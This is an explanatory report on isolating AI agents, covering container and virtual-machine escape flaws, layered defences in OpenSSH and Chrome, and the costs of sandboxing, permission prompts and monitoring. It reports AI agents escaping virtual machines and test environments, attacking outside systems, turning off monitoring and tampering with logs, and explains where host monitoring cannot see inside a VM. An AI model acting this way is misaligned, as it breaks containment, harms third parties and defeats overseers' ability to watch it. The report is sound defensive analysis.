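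These numbers are too small to rank the engines, but the kinds of flaw differ. Two of the gVisor flaws leaked information about the host, and its only published escape dates from 2018. One of the two Firecracker flaws is a memory error in an emulated device. The other is in a helper program that could follow a symbolic link and overwrite files on the host, much as runc's tools have done. Nobody had demonstrated a takeover of the host using either flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call the two flaws Firecracker's first escape-class flaws, although their history of the engine includes a potential escape from before 2021. The Cloud Hypervisor flaw is a memory error in an emulated disk.

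libkrun's zero is the least informative number in the table. Its developers run no public programme of fuzzing, which means automated testing with malformed input, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it. They left it out of their ranking because nobody seems to have looked hard.

Larger virtual machines imitate more devices, and people have escaped them in contests and in real attacks. In March 2025 Broadcom, the owner of VMware, patched three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Used together, the flaws could let someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine escape to the host. Two months later, at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, a researcher won $150,000 for the contest's first successful attack on VMware's ESXi hypervisor. Google also announced a contest for virtual machines, kvmCTF, but SecurityWeek reported that it would pay for escapes through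 KVM and not for flaws in QEMU, a widely used program that imitates devices. Few wins in kvmCTF would therefore be weak evidence that a complete virtual machine is safe.

### Misconfiguration

Most published container escapes exploit flaws in container runtimes and the tools around them. Kernel flaws matter most when the container is well configured and the attacker is already inside it. The few known flaws in small virtual machines come mainly from emulated devices. Misconfiguration may well cause more failures than any of these, but the data on it are the worst.

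Counts of reported flaws leave out most escapes, because they can't show how often escapes happen through settings that allow too much access. In their threat model, containerd's developers state that the program, which manages container runtimes, must stop a container from gaining more access than its settings allow. If the settings allow too much, containerd has still worked correctly, so nobody files a vulnerability report.

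A common example is Docker's "privileged" mode. Developers often switch it on because they need one extra permission, but it also removes the call filter, the other limits on permissions and the separation from the host's devices. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found this mode hard-coded in Daytona, a sandbox product for AI agents, so its customers could not turn on the call filter or three other protections without editing the source. Lin and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much looser settings increase the risk, since adding a single network permission raised the number of working exploits from four to 11.

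*Abusing Privileged and Unprivileged Linux Containers* (Hertz, 2016) already attributed many container weaknesses to insecure defaults or to the design itself. *A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) sorted container vulnerabilities into 47 categories across 11 routes of attack, according to *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025). Those counts give an idea of how many things an operator has to get right, but not of how often each goes wrong. The available frequency figure is weak. Splunk's *Container Security, Explained* cites a survey in which 67% of respondents had a serious misconfiguration in their container systems, but gives neither a date nor a definition of "serious" with the figure.

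AI companies also make such mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found that its models had attacked real organisations' systems in three incidents involving six runs. The models did not need to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner had left the test machines with internet access that both the prompt and the plan ruled out.

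### What AI does to the historical rate

A barrier may have few known escapes because it is strong or because few capable people have tried to get through it. For most companies the difference hardly mattered, because attackers with a working virtual-machine escape were rare and had better targets. It matters much more if AI enables many more attackers to develop such escapes.

Fan and colleagues built a system around language models that searched 82 code repositories for the path flaws described above. It found 20 unreported flaws, equal to 43% of the total for the previous decade, and took about seven minutes per program on average. The system had the earlier flaws as a guide, so this is evidence that it can find more flaws of a known kind, not that it can discover new kinds. Kernel flaws have also become easier to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel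 0-Day in net/sched* reports that an intern at the security firm STAR Labs, working on the Linux kernel for the first time, used AI to find a years-old flaw that gives an ordinary user administrator rights. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), the intern describes putting speed ahead of fully understanding every part of the exploit.

In August 2026, Dinaburg reported for the security firm Trail of Bits that an AI model had escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*). A month earlier, according to Willison, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

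A forecast that escapes will stay rare because they have been rare assumes that the amount of skilled searching for flaws stays about the same. Once people can buy that searching by the hour, the number of escapes depends more on how many flaws remain and how quickly operators install fixes, neither of which the historical count measures. Defenders can buy the same searches, as Fan and colleagues did when they sent patches to the affected projects. But the agent inside the sandbox may now have this skill too, in which case someone who manipulates it through text does not need to know how to escape a virtual machine.

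Some security specialists think these incidents are due more to weak sandboxes than to the models' abilities. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have managed the same kind of escape, and that people are surprised only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes are more secure. Several commenters on Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) argue that virtual machines were never meant to be sandboxes, and one says they were originally meant to run several trusted systems on one computer.

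Some evidence for this view comes from Dinaburg's test of Firecracker, quoted by another reader, in which the model crashed the host but did not escape. This was only one test, and Dinaburg allowed that the model might have succeeded with more time, but it suggests that a smaller attack surface still helps. But the objection does not justify the old estimate. If ordinary virtual machines were always weak, the low number of known escapes was never evidence that they were strong, and a company that relied on that number was depending on a shortage of attackers.

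## How do layered defences keep one flaw from becoming an escape?

Nobody can remove every flaw from a large program, and the number of capable attackers may be growing. Designers therefore try to set up several barriers, so that an attacker who exploits one flaw gains little from it. Security engineers call this defence in depth. It works best when the barriers fail for different reasons, and much less well when they all depend on the same component.

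### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs administrator rights to check passwords and open sessions, and in early versions the process that handled each connection kept those rights throughout. A flaw anywhere in that process, even in the code that unpacked compressed data, could give a stranger full control of the machine.

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) splits the server process in two. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, the child runs under an otherwise unused user identity and sees an empty directory instead of the file system. A privileged parent, the monitor, carries out the child's requests, such as checking a password, only if they are valid at that stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives an invalid one. The server's private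 key stays in the monitor, so the child sends data there for signing and gets back only the signature.

After the split, about two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues roughly estimated that, if errors are spread evenly, two thirds of future errors would no longer give an attacker extra rights. The design did better on the five flaws they examined, and would have kept administrator rights from attackers in every case. Nobody knew about some of these flaws when they wrote the code. One was in a third-party compression library, where an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

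Five flaws are a small sample, and containing them did not make them harmless. Two arose after login, when an attacker would still have had all the rights of the logged-in user. Even so, OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

### Chrome's renderer and broker

When Google released Chrome in 2008, other browsers ran as a single process, usually with all the user's rights. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe how Chrome divided the work. A renderer interprets web pages under a Windows identity so restricted that it fails almost every access check. A second process, which they call the "browser kernel", has the user's rights and acts as a broker, meaning that it performs selected operations on behalf of a confined process. Loading a page works roughly like this:

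1. The renderer sends the broker an address. The broker accepts any ordinary web address but normally refuses the address of a file on the user's disk.
2. The broker fetches the page and passes the unparsed content to the renderer.
3. The renderer parses the page, decodes its images, runs its scripts and draws the result as a bitmap, a plain grid of pixels, in memory.
4. The broker copies the bitmap to the part of the screen reserved for the page.
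5. The operating system sends keystrokes and clicks to the broker, which forwards them to the renderer only when the user is working in the page.

The messages between the renderer and the broker are deliberately narrow. A renderer can upload a file only after the user selects it in a window that the broker displays. When a website supplies a small icon for the browser's interface, the broker sends it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a bitmap, so a flaw in the image decoder can't give an attacker control of the broker.

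To test the design, Barth and colleagues took 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008, and asked which part of Chrome each would have been in. They placed 87 in the renderer. They judged that the sandbox would have contained 38 (70%) of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run code. Of the other 16, they placed 11 in the broker and could not place five.

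This was the designers' own estimate, based on flaws in other companies' products. They also counted a flaw as contained if it did not let the attacker install malware, record keystrokes in other programs or steal files. An attacker who controlled a renderer could still take the cookies that kept the user logged in to every website. Chrome later narrowed this gap with Site Isolation. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's rights.

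The 11 flaws in the broker were harder to deal with. Eight came from failing to check the inputs to system calls. Barth and colleagues did not expect more sandboxing to help with these, because the browser has to make those calls at some point.

Shortly before the first beta release, the team learned of a flaw in the renderer's XML library that let a page retrieve content from addresses it should not have been able to reach. The broker's usual checks blocked requests for local files, even though nobody had designed them for this flaw. The broker still allowed requests to other websites, because many legitimate pages load images from other sites. A broker can block the kinds of request that no page needs, but it can't tell a harmful request from an ordinary one if they look the same.

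### The layers that came later

The operating system's kernel is a common escape route, and Chrome now limits how much of it a renderer can reach. On Linux it filters system calls, and on Windows it blocks calls to the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics, according to vulnerability researcher Esage's (2026) inventory of Chrome's defences.

Chrome also moved graphics and network code into separate processes. The graphics process has a sandbox, but the sandbox has to allow whatever the graphics driver needs, so much of the driver remains open to attack. Chromium still calls the network code, which was inside the broker in 2008, "a large, soft target" because it reads complicated data from anyone on the internet. According to Chromium's documentation, the network process does not run in a sandbox by default on Windows, and Bawa reported in April 2026 that the team was still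 experimenting with one. Moving code into its own process doesn't protect the user much if that process keeps the user's rights.

Another layer is inside the renderer, around V8, the engine that runs JavaScript. V8's developers report that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 started with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60% of these flaws were in V8. Writing V8 in a safer programming language would not prevent many of them, because V8 compiles JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. If an error makes the compiler leave out a necessary safety check, the machine code can corrupt memory even if the compiler itself is written in a safer language.

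The developers of the V8 sandbox therefore assume that an attacker can already change anything in V8's heap, the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects. They put the heap in a reserved one-terabyte region. Objects in the heap store 40-bit distances from the start of the region instead of full memory addresses. Forty bits can't express a distance of more than a terabyte, so even a corrupted value points somewhere inside the region. To refer to anything outside it, an object stores the number of an entry in a table that the attacker can't reach.

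An attacker now typically needs three flaws to attack the rest of the computer through V8, according to OffensiveCon's *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024): one in V8, one in the V8 sandbox and one in the sandbox around the process. Flaws in the V8 sandbox are still available to some attackers. Esage lists it among the defences with known bypasses, and Bawa (2026), in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*, describes continuing work to reduce its known problems.

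Memory-safe languages such as Rust remove many flaws before any sandbox has to contain them. By the end of 2025, Chrome's developers had replaced the C code that decoded PNG images with a Rust version. They have also started a Rust rewrite of the part of the broker that checks what each confined process may do. Arghire reports that most of the 353 security fixes in Chrome 156 were for memory bugs, so such changes could matter a great deal. But Google writes that the vast majority of Chromium's code is still C++. A safe language also can't stop a program from trusting the wrong request. Chrome's 13-year-old escape relied on that mistake, which a programmer could probably make in Rust too.

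### Chrome's Rule of 2

Chrome's developers use *The Rule Of 2*, from *Chromium Docs*, to decide which code must go in a sandbox. Under the rule, a component may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Willison dates the rule to 2019, and Meta later adapted it for AI agents.

Input counts as untrustworthy if it has a complicated format or comes from a source that Chrome can't verify. Unsafe languages are those without memory safety, such as C and C++. High privilege is relative, but it includes any process with the full rights of the user's account. If a proposed feature combines all three, the security team generally won't approve it until the developers remove one.

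| What developers remove | How they do it | Example in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe language | Write the component in a memory-safe language | The broker's JSON parser, now in Rust |
| High privilege | Handle the input in a sandboxed process | The tool that checks downloaded ZIP files |
| Untrustworthy input | Accept only data with a cryptographically verified source | Components that Google delivers to the browser |

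Developers can also convert risky data into a simpler form. For instance, a sandboxed process decodes a PNG image and passes a bitmap to the privileged process. If an attacker takes over the sandboxed process, the privileged one still only has to read a very simple format. The procedure for website icons already worked this way in 2008.

The rule has exceptions. The code that decodes messages between processes is written in C++ for speed, even though a message may come from a compromised renderer. The Chromium project accepts this risk because the format is simple and well suited to automated testing. The project also acknowledges that the network process on Windows violates the rule.

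The rule mainly targets memory corruption, which apparently caused all but about five of the 130 critical Chrome bugs on public record in March 2019. It was not meant to make the content of the input trustworthy. The Chromium project warns that a program can decode a file path without any memory error and still get a path that leads somewhere forbidden. Likewise, a language model can read a stranger's email without any memory error and then do what the stranger wants.

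### When does another layer help?

Suppose a program has two layers of defence, and each fails once in 100 attacks. These numbers are invented. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in the same attack once in $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ attacks. Now suppose there is also a shared flaw, perhaps in the kernel that enforces both layers, which defeats both at once in one attack in 1,000. If $s$ is the probability of the shared failure, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the layers fail separately, the probability of an escape is

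$$P = s + (1-s)\,p_1 p_2 = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011$$

That is 11 escapes in 10,000 attacks, and ten of them come from the shared flaw. The designer could now respond in several ways:

| Change to the design | Escapes per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Make one layer ten times as reliable | 10.1 |
| Add a third layer that the shared flaw also defeats | 10.0 |
| Halve the rate of the shared flaw | 6.0 |
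| Add a third layer that the shared flaw does not affect | 0.1 |

The third layer in the table fails once in 100 attacks, like the first two, but how much it helps depends almost entirely on whether the shared flaw defeats it too. Before adding a layer, a designer should therefore ask which single flaw would let an attacker through every layer, including the new one.

On Linux the usual answer is a flaw in the shared kernel. A system-call filter is useful mostly because it blocks access to some of these flaws, which reduces $s$. gVisor and virtual machines reduce it further.

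A single browser flaw may also be enough to get past two layers of defence. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-12726-1* (2026), a software distributor's update notice, lists two Chrome flaws that could each allow a sandbox escape. An attacker could use the first, in the code that assembles a page for display, only after compromising the renderer. The notice gives no such condition for the second, in graphics code on Android. If that description is complete, an attacker needed only the second flaw, although the design was supposed to require two. The notice rates the second flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity and the first 8.3.

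The V8 sandbox is more plausibly an independent layer. Flaws in V8 tend to be subtle logic errors, whereas nearly all the sandbox flaws that V8's developers had found by 2024 were simple memory errors, such as a missing check on a number that an attacker could change. Compiler hardening and automated tests catch many of these simpler errors. The developers admitted that they had very little data, but under the calculation, a layer adds more protection when it fails for different reasons from the one before it.

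The calculation treats attacks as random draws, but skilled attackers can test a chain of flaws on their own machines and use it only once it works. It may then succeed against nearly everyone who runs the same version. A second layer helps against these attackers by forcing them to find another flaw, keep it secret and replace it when somebody fixes it.

Independent layers also lose value quickly when attackers get better at breaking all of them. If flaws became easier to find and each layer's failure rate rose from one in 100 to one in 10, two independent layers would fail together once in 100 attacks instead of once in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. The same multiplication helps defenders when they make both layers more reliable.

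### Repair as a layer

Finding and fixing flaws adds another layer of defence, because an attack that chains several flaws fails once any one of them is fixed. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that each flaw an attacker holds has a 20% chance of being fixed in any month, independently of the others. An attack that needs one flaw then has an 80% chance of still working a month later, while an attack that needs three has a chance of $0.8^3$, or about 51%.

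A fix protects only the people who have installed it. In Chrome's early days, *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano) noted that many users kept running old versions after a patch came out. Chrome's code is also public, so attackers can study a fix before users receive it. Google uses the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix appearing in the public code and reaching users' machines.

Google first shortened the part of the patch gap that it controls. It reported in 2022 that the time from fix to release had fallen from 35 days in Chrome 76 to an average of 18 days in the versions that followed. It introduced weekly security updates in 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*), and in July 2026 it was testing two a week. On 8 September 2026 it halved the time between major versions from four weeks to two. Mason and Ravichandran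 (2026) give the patch gap as one reason in *Fresher features, faster fixes*.

Urgent repairs can be even faster. On 6 November 2026, Google received an anonymous report of the XML flaw that attackers were exploiting that month, and Kovacs described the released patch four days later.

Users may now take longer to restart their browser than Google takes to release a repair. Google says it takes one or two days to assess, fix, test and release a repair, and that the wait for the user to restart can add significantly to the risk. Chrome downloads updates in the background, but the new version takes effect only after a restart. Since Chrome 150, the Mac version has restarted itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing "dynamic patching", which would replace renderers and other background processes with updated ones while the browser keeps running. This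 is possible only because Chrome is already divided into processes, which helps with repair as well as containment.

Some companies choose a longer gap because they need time to test changes. Chrome's Extended Stable channel, which is meant for them, still gets a new major version only every eight weeks. Mason and Ravichandran call the two-week channel the most secure choice and recommend it for most business users.

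### Does each layer add flaws of its own?

Every barrier is itself code, with flaws of its own. Privilege separation added about 3,000 lines to OpenSSH, or 7%, and Provos and colleagues warned that attackers could send malformed requests to the monitor it introduced. Esage points out that a flaw in Chrome's broker is by definition a sandbox escape.

A larger program can still have less code that matters to an attacker. Before privilege separation, all of OpenSSH's code ran with administrator rights. Afterwards, about 8,400 of some 26,000 lines did, and only 900 of those were in the monitor. Similarly, an attacker who takes over Chrome's page-handling code needs a second flaw, such as one in the broker, to reach the user's files. In a single-process browser, taking over the page-handling code was enough.

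A useful test of a new layer is what an attacker gains by defeating it. An attacker who breaks out of the V8 sandbox controls the renderer process, but before the sandbox existed, a V8 flaw alone was enough to gain that control. Even if the sandbox proves weak, it is unlikely to leave users worse off than before, apart from a slowdown of around 1% or less.

The objection is much stronger when the new code has more privileges than the program it confines, as container runtimes such as runc do. A flaw in the runtime may let the program take full control of the machine, by a route that would not have existed if the operator had run it as an ordinary user without the container. Designers can reduce this danger by keeping the privileged part small, limiting the requests it accepts and writing it in a memory-safe language.

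In early 2026, Esage spent several weeks attacking Chrome and found memory-corruption flaws in the renderer, the network process and the broker. Some of the resulting exploits got past Chrome's protections, but others were stopped despite Esage's best efforts. This is one researcher's account, and the technical details are not yet public, but it suggests that the added layers block some attacks, even though they also give attackers more code to target.

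New features probably add more flaws to a browser than its defences do. Google noted in 2022 that browsers were becoming as complex as operating systems, with access to files, 3D graphics and connected devices, and that "more complexity means more bugs". The Rule of 2 limits this growth, but Chromium acknowledges that the rule also stops developers from shipping some features. In the same document, Chromium considers giving each website its own network process, which would greatly reduce the harm from a network flaw but also "explode the number of processes Chromium needs".

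## What does isolation cost?

Every barrier has drawbacks, and the ones researchers measure most often are slower execution and higher memory use. Isolation can also stop a program from doing its job, take up the user's attention with permission requests, and hide the program from the people meant to monitor it. These other drawbacks may matter more for AI agents, because many agents spend most of their time waiting for a model to respond.

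### Why gVisor slows some programs and not others

gVisor leaves ordinary computation alone. The processor runs the program's own instructions directly, as gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains, so a calculation takes as long as it would without a sandbox. The delay comes when the program makes a system call, which gVisor's second kernel, the Sentry, has to answer, sometimes with help from the host's kernel or the helper process.

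Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, timed these routes by building the same simple call, which reads the clock, in three different ways. In the faster of gVisor's two modes at the time, they got these averages:

| Who handles the call | Microseconds per call |
|---|---|
| Host kernel, from an ordinary Docker container | 0.29 |
| Sentry alone | 0.63 |
| Sentry, with a call to the host | 5.96 |
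| Sentry, with the helper process | 45.5 |

Opening and closing a file on the host, which needed the helper, took 216 times as long as in an ordinary container. Reading small files was 11 times slower, memory allocation 2.5 times slower and large downloads 2.8 times slower. Small downloads ran at about the same speed, and starting and removing a container took 1.12 seconds instead of 1.01.

The slowdown depends on how often a program makes system calls. Engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant wrote in gVisor's *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021) that most of their applications made fewer than 200,000 a second. At 200,000 calls a second, the extra 0.34 microseconds for each call that the Sentry handles alone would add about 7% to the running time. If every call needed the helper, one second of work would take about ten seconds.

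*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), by the makers of a rival product, Edera, also found that gVisor's slowdown depends on the workload. gVisor was within 0.3% of Docker's speed at checking prime numbers, but it took about 15 times as long as Docker in a test with a simple web server, which does little except receive requests and send files.

Some of gVisor's overhead is unavoidable because it protects the host by intercepting calls, but some came from immature code and design choices that its developers have since revised. A 2023 change let the Sentry avoid the helper for many file operations and made one basic operation more than twice as fast. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (2023) acknowledges that the sandbox now relies less on its call filter and more on Linux's own protections for files, so part of the speedup came from trusting the host's kernel with more.

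### Memory and start-up time

Cloud companies care about memory because it limits how many customers fit on one machine. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the old choice between secure but heavy virtual machines and light but less secure containers as "unacceptable to public infrastructure providers". A server with a terabyte of memory can hold about 8,000 of the smallest programs that Amazon's customers run, at 128 MB each, before any overhead for isolation. The paper puts that overhead at about 3 MB for each Firecracker virtual machine, compared with 131 MB for one built on QEMU. For 8,000 programs, the total is about 24 GB with Firecracker and just over a terabyte with QEMU, which is about as much as the programs themselves need.

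Firecracker managed about 13,000 disk operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Its virtual machines booted in 100 to 150 milliseconds, but *Goldilocks Isolation* reports 2.4 seconds for the full startup, up to a running container, compared with 0.57 seconds for Docker and 0.68 for gVisor. Operators can avoid some of the wait by starting sandboxes in advance or restoring saved ones. *Blink and it's back* (Chen, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that gVisor can restore a 2 GiB sandbox in 939 milliseconds from disk, or 71 if the saved files are already in memory.

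The main overhead of Chrome's Site Isolation, which keeps different websites in separate renderer processes, is also memory. In October 2018 Google compared equal groups of Windows users with and without it. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but total memory use rose by only 9 to 13%, because each renderer had less to do. Pages began to appear at most 2.3% later. Laboratory tests of single pages showed much larger increases in memory use, including 89% for one site. The increase was smaller for real users because they have several tabs open, and Chrome can let tabs showing the same site share a process.

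### What an agent loses while it waits for a model

A sandbox slows an agent's local work, such as running commands and reading files, but it does not slow the model, which usually runs on someone else's servers. If local work makes up a share $f$ of the total time, and the sandbox makes it take a fraction $r$ longer, the whole task takes longer by

$$\Delta = f \times r$$

In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) tested a design that puts an agent and the supervisor enforcing its rules in separate virtual machines. They ran 12 tasks six times each. Without the separation, a task took 85.7 seconds on average: 65.9 waiting for the model, 4.3 on remote tools and 15.5 on local work. Separation made the local work, which was 18% of the total time, 33% slower. The formula therefore gives an increase of $0.18 \times 0.33$, or about 6%. The measured increase was 7%, partly because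 the remote tools also happened to take longer. Their baseline already had a sandbox inside a virtual machine, so the 7% is the slowdown from adding the second machine, not from sandboxing as a whole.

gVisor also adds little delay compared with the time agents spend waiting for a model's reply. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while a model's reply takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. File reads are 20 to 40% slower, but this hardly affects how quickly the agents respond.

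Coding agents often do much more local work. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded 144 coding runs in containers. The model accounted for only 40 to 45% of the time, tools for 13 to 24%, and starting the container and the agent for 31 to 48%. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) gives tools between 13% and 48%, depending on the agent and the tasks. At the other extreme, sandboxed work took 2.3% of the time for a DeepSeek model in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026). Applying the same one-third slowdown to each gives a rough range:

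| Workload | Share of time outside the model that a sandbox could slow | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model on general tasks | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Abdollahi and colleagues' 12 tasks | 18% | 6% |
| Slowest case in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure* | 48% | 16% |
| Zheng and colleagues' coding tasks, with start-up | 55–60% | 18–20% |

The studies define local work differently, and a real sandbox would not slow everything equally. Still, it is a poor assumption that an agent that compiles and tests software all day mostly waits for the model. That assumption will become less accurate if models get faster and local tools do not.

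Large operators can reduce the slowdown $r$ itself. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, describe running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. They compared gVisor with ordinary containers side by side more than 74,000 times, fixed the slow cases, and say they have essentially closed the gap. Their account appears on gVisor's own site, but few other operators have tested gVisor at close to this scale.

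Memory is a tighter limit, but the agents themselves use most of it. Zheng and colleagues' agents used about 185 MB at rest and as much as 2 to 4 GB during some tool calls. If each agent reserved its peak, a machine with 128 GB could hold only 32 to 64 of them, and its processors would be less than 36% busy. Firecracker's 3 MB per virtual machine would make almost no difference.

### Paying for two barriers

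Different sandboxes stop different attacks, so an operator can't avoid these costs by picking the best one. In a benchmark published in July 2026, *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, Red Hat ran the same coding agent in three set-ups: a small virtual machine, an ordinary container with OpenShell (Nvidia's software for restricting an agent's files and network traffic), and both together.

| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
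|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an outside server | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exploiting a flaw in the shared kernel | Blocked | Escaped | Blocked |

For the first attack, Red Hat assumed that a prompt injection had worked and ran the harmful request directly, so the test does not measure how often a model would obey. The virtual machine let the data out because it is not designed to check where traffic goes. The second attack used a Linux flaw, present since 2017, that let one container alter the cached copies of files that other containers were using. OpenShell relied on the same kernel and could not stop it.

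Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product, and the benchmark included only one attack of each kind, but the result follows from how the two barriers work. The benchmark did not measure speed or memory. Abdollahi and colleagues' 7% is the closest available estimate of the overhead of combining OpenShell with stronger isolation, although they used different hardware and a different design.

### What stops working

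A sandbox that denies network access can stop an agent from sending out stolen data, but it also stops the agent from looking up documentation or downloading the software libraries it needs. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, installing packages took about 10% of the time agents spent on shell commands. The operator can install packages beforehand, but has to guess what each task will need. Zheng and colleagues' ready-made containers averaged 3.5 GB, while the system in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* uses a single 1.1 GB container for all tasks because the models download the rest as they work.

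Denying access to files limits an agent just as much. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains that code run by its claude.ai chat service stays in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files and no storage beyond the session. An attacker can do very little there, but the agent also can't tidy a folder on the user's computer or return to a project the next day.

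Isolation can also break software it was not meant to restrict. In 2019 gVisor did not support 108 of Linux's 319 system calls, so a program that needed one of them could fail. *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that Amazon uncovered two bugs in a common web library and one in its own code when it turned off hyperthreading, a change that should not have affected how programs behaved. Hyperthreading is a processor feature that lets one core run two tasks at once. Red Hat notes that a system call filter could have blocked the part of the kernel its second attack exploited, but the filter would also have broken encryption software that uses that part legitimately.

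Using more memory for isolation can sometimes restore lost function. The Spectre processor flaws, disclosed in 2018, let a web page infer data held elsewhere in its process. In response, browser makers made their clocks less precise and switched off a feature for sharing memory, which disrupted web applications such as AutoCAD. Site Isolation used more memory but left less of the data worth stealing in the same process as a malicious page, so Chrome could restore both the more precise clocks and the memory-sharing feature.

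Anthropic made a different tradeoff with Cowork, its agent for office work. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside, but the code that the agent executes still runs inside. It also moved out local tool servers, the programs that connect the agent to other software, because some of them had to work with databases on the host. Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security, but the virtual machine now confines less than it did.

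Users have limited information about the risk when they decide whether to keep a sandbox on. When it blocks a task, they see the failure immediately. If they turn it off, the task works and usually nothing bad happens, so the decision seems right. Turning it off also tends to remove far more protection than the task requires, as Docker's privileged mode does. A sandbox that allows narrow exceptions may therefore protect people better than a stricter one that they have to turn off.

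### Permission prompts

Asking the user to approve actions means nobody has to decide in advance what to allow, but it depends on the user's attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, first worked this way. It could read files freely but asked before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Anthropic reports that "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks, and that users gave each prompt less attention as they saw more of them.

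The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless, since a perfectly careful user would approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. But someone who has just approved dozens of harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and an attacker needs only one approval. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did, but interrupted it more often partway through. They had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which works only if they can notice and recognise it in time.

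Anthropic then added a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, Claude Code can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but has no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. The reduction doesn't show whether people judge the remaining prompts more carefully, and Anthropic gives no approval rate for them.

A second model can answer prompts in the user's place. Claude Code's "auto mode" blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions in which the agent goes further than it should. If 10 of every 10,000 commands went too far (an invented rate), auto mode would stop about eight of them, miss two, and block about 40 harmless commands. Someone who reviewed every blocked command would find about five false alarms for each real problem, which could bring the fatigue back.

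Approval prompts also take time. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed 253,391 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The calls took 418 hours in total, and for 18.6% of that time the tool itself was not running. The median idle time was 0.13 seconds per call, but for the slowest 1% of calls it was 10 seconds or more. Waiting for approval by a person or a program may explain the long delays, although idle time also includes other delays, such as starting a shell.

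Some designs get permission without asking the user an extra question. Picking a file in Chrome's upload window also grants access to it, and selecting a folder for Cowork to work in does something similar. The user makes one decision about something familiar instead of judging a series of shell commands. This works less well for network access, because few people know in advance which servers a task will need.

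### What monitoring can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their employees' computers to monitor for suspicious behaviour, such as an unfamiliar program opening many files. This software relies on the host's operating system to report what each program does. Programs inside a virtual machine use the virtual machine's own kernel instead of the host's, so the software detects the virtual machine as a single program and can't monitor what happens inside it.

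The boundary that keeps the agent's system calls away from the host also keeps them out of the host's records. Companies' security teams raised this problem with Anthropic when they evaluated Cowork. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

An attacker who took over a virtual machine could disable any monitoring software inside it. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits that found some agents had turned off monitoring and tampered with logs. Their design therefore keeps the log in the supervisor's separate machine. In the design's strictest form, each new encrypted connection waits until an outside service has stored a record of it. This wait averages 259 milliseconds and lengthened the average task by 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds.

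Edera also monitors its virtual machines from outside, by routing all their network traffic through a component it watches. Records of this traffic can show that an agent contacted a mail server, but not whether it did so for its user or for an attacker.

### Who pays, and how that shapes the defaults

Isolation tends to be strong by default when the company that chooses it would also suffer from an escape. Amazon pays for the memory its virtual machines use, but its whole business would be damaged if one customer broke into another's data, so it had good reason to develop a cheaper virtual machine. Tencent made gVisor the default for training agents. It runs millions of sandboxes a day, enough to justify having engineers find and fix each slow case, which a small company could hardly do.

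Browser makers decide how much of their users' memory goes to isolation. On desktop computers, Google accepted 9 to 13% more memory use and turned on Site Isolation for everyone. On Android in 2019, Site Isolation protected only sites where users enter passwords, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019). This was presumably because phones had less memory to spare.

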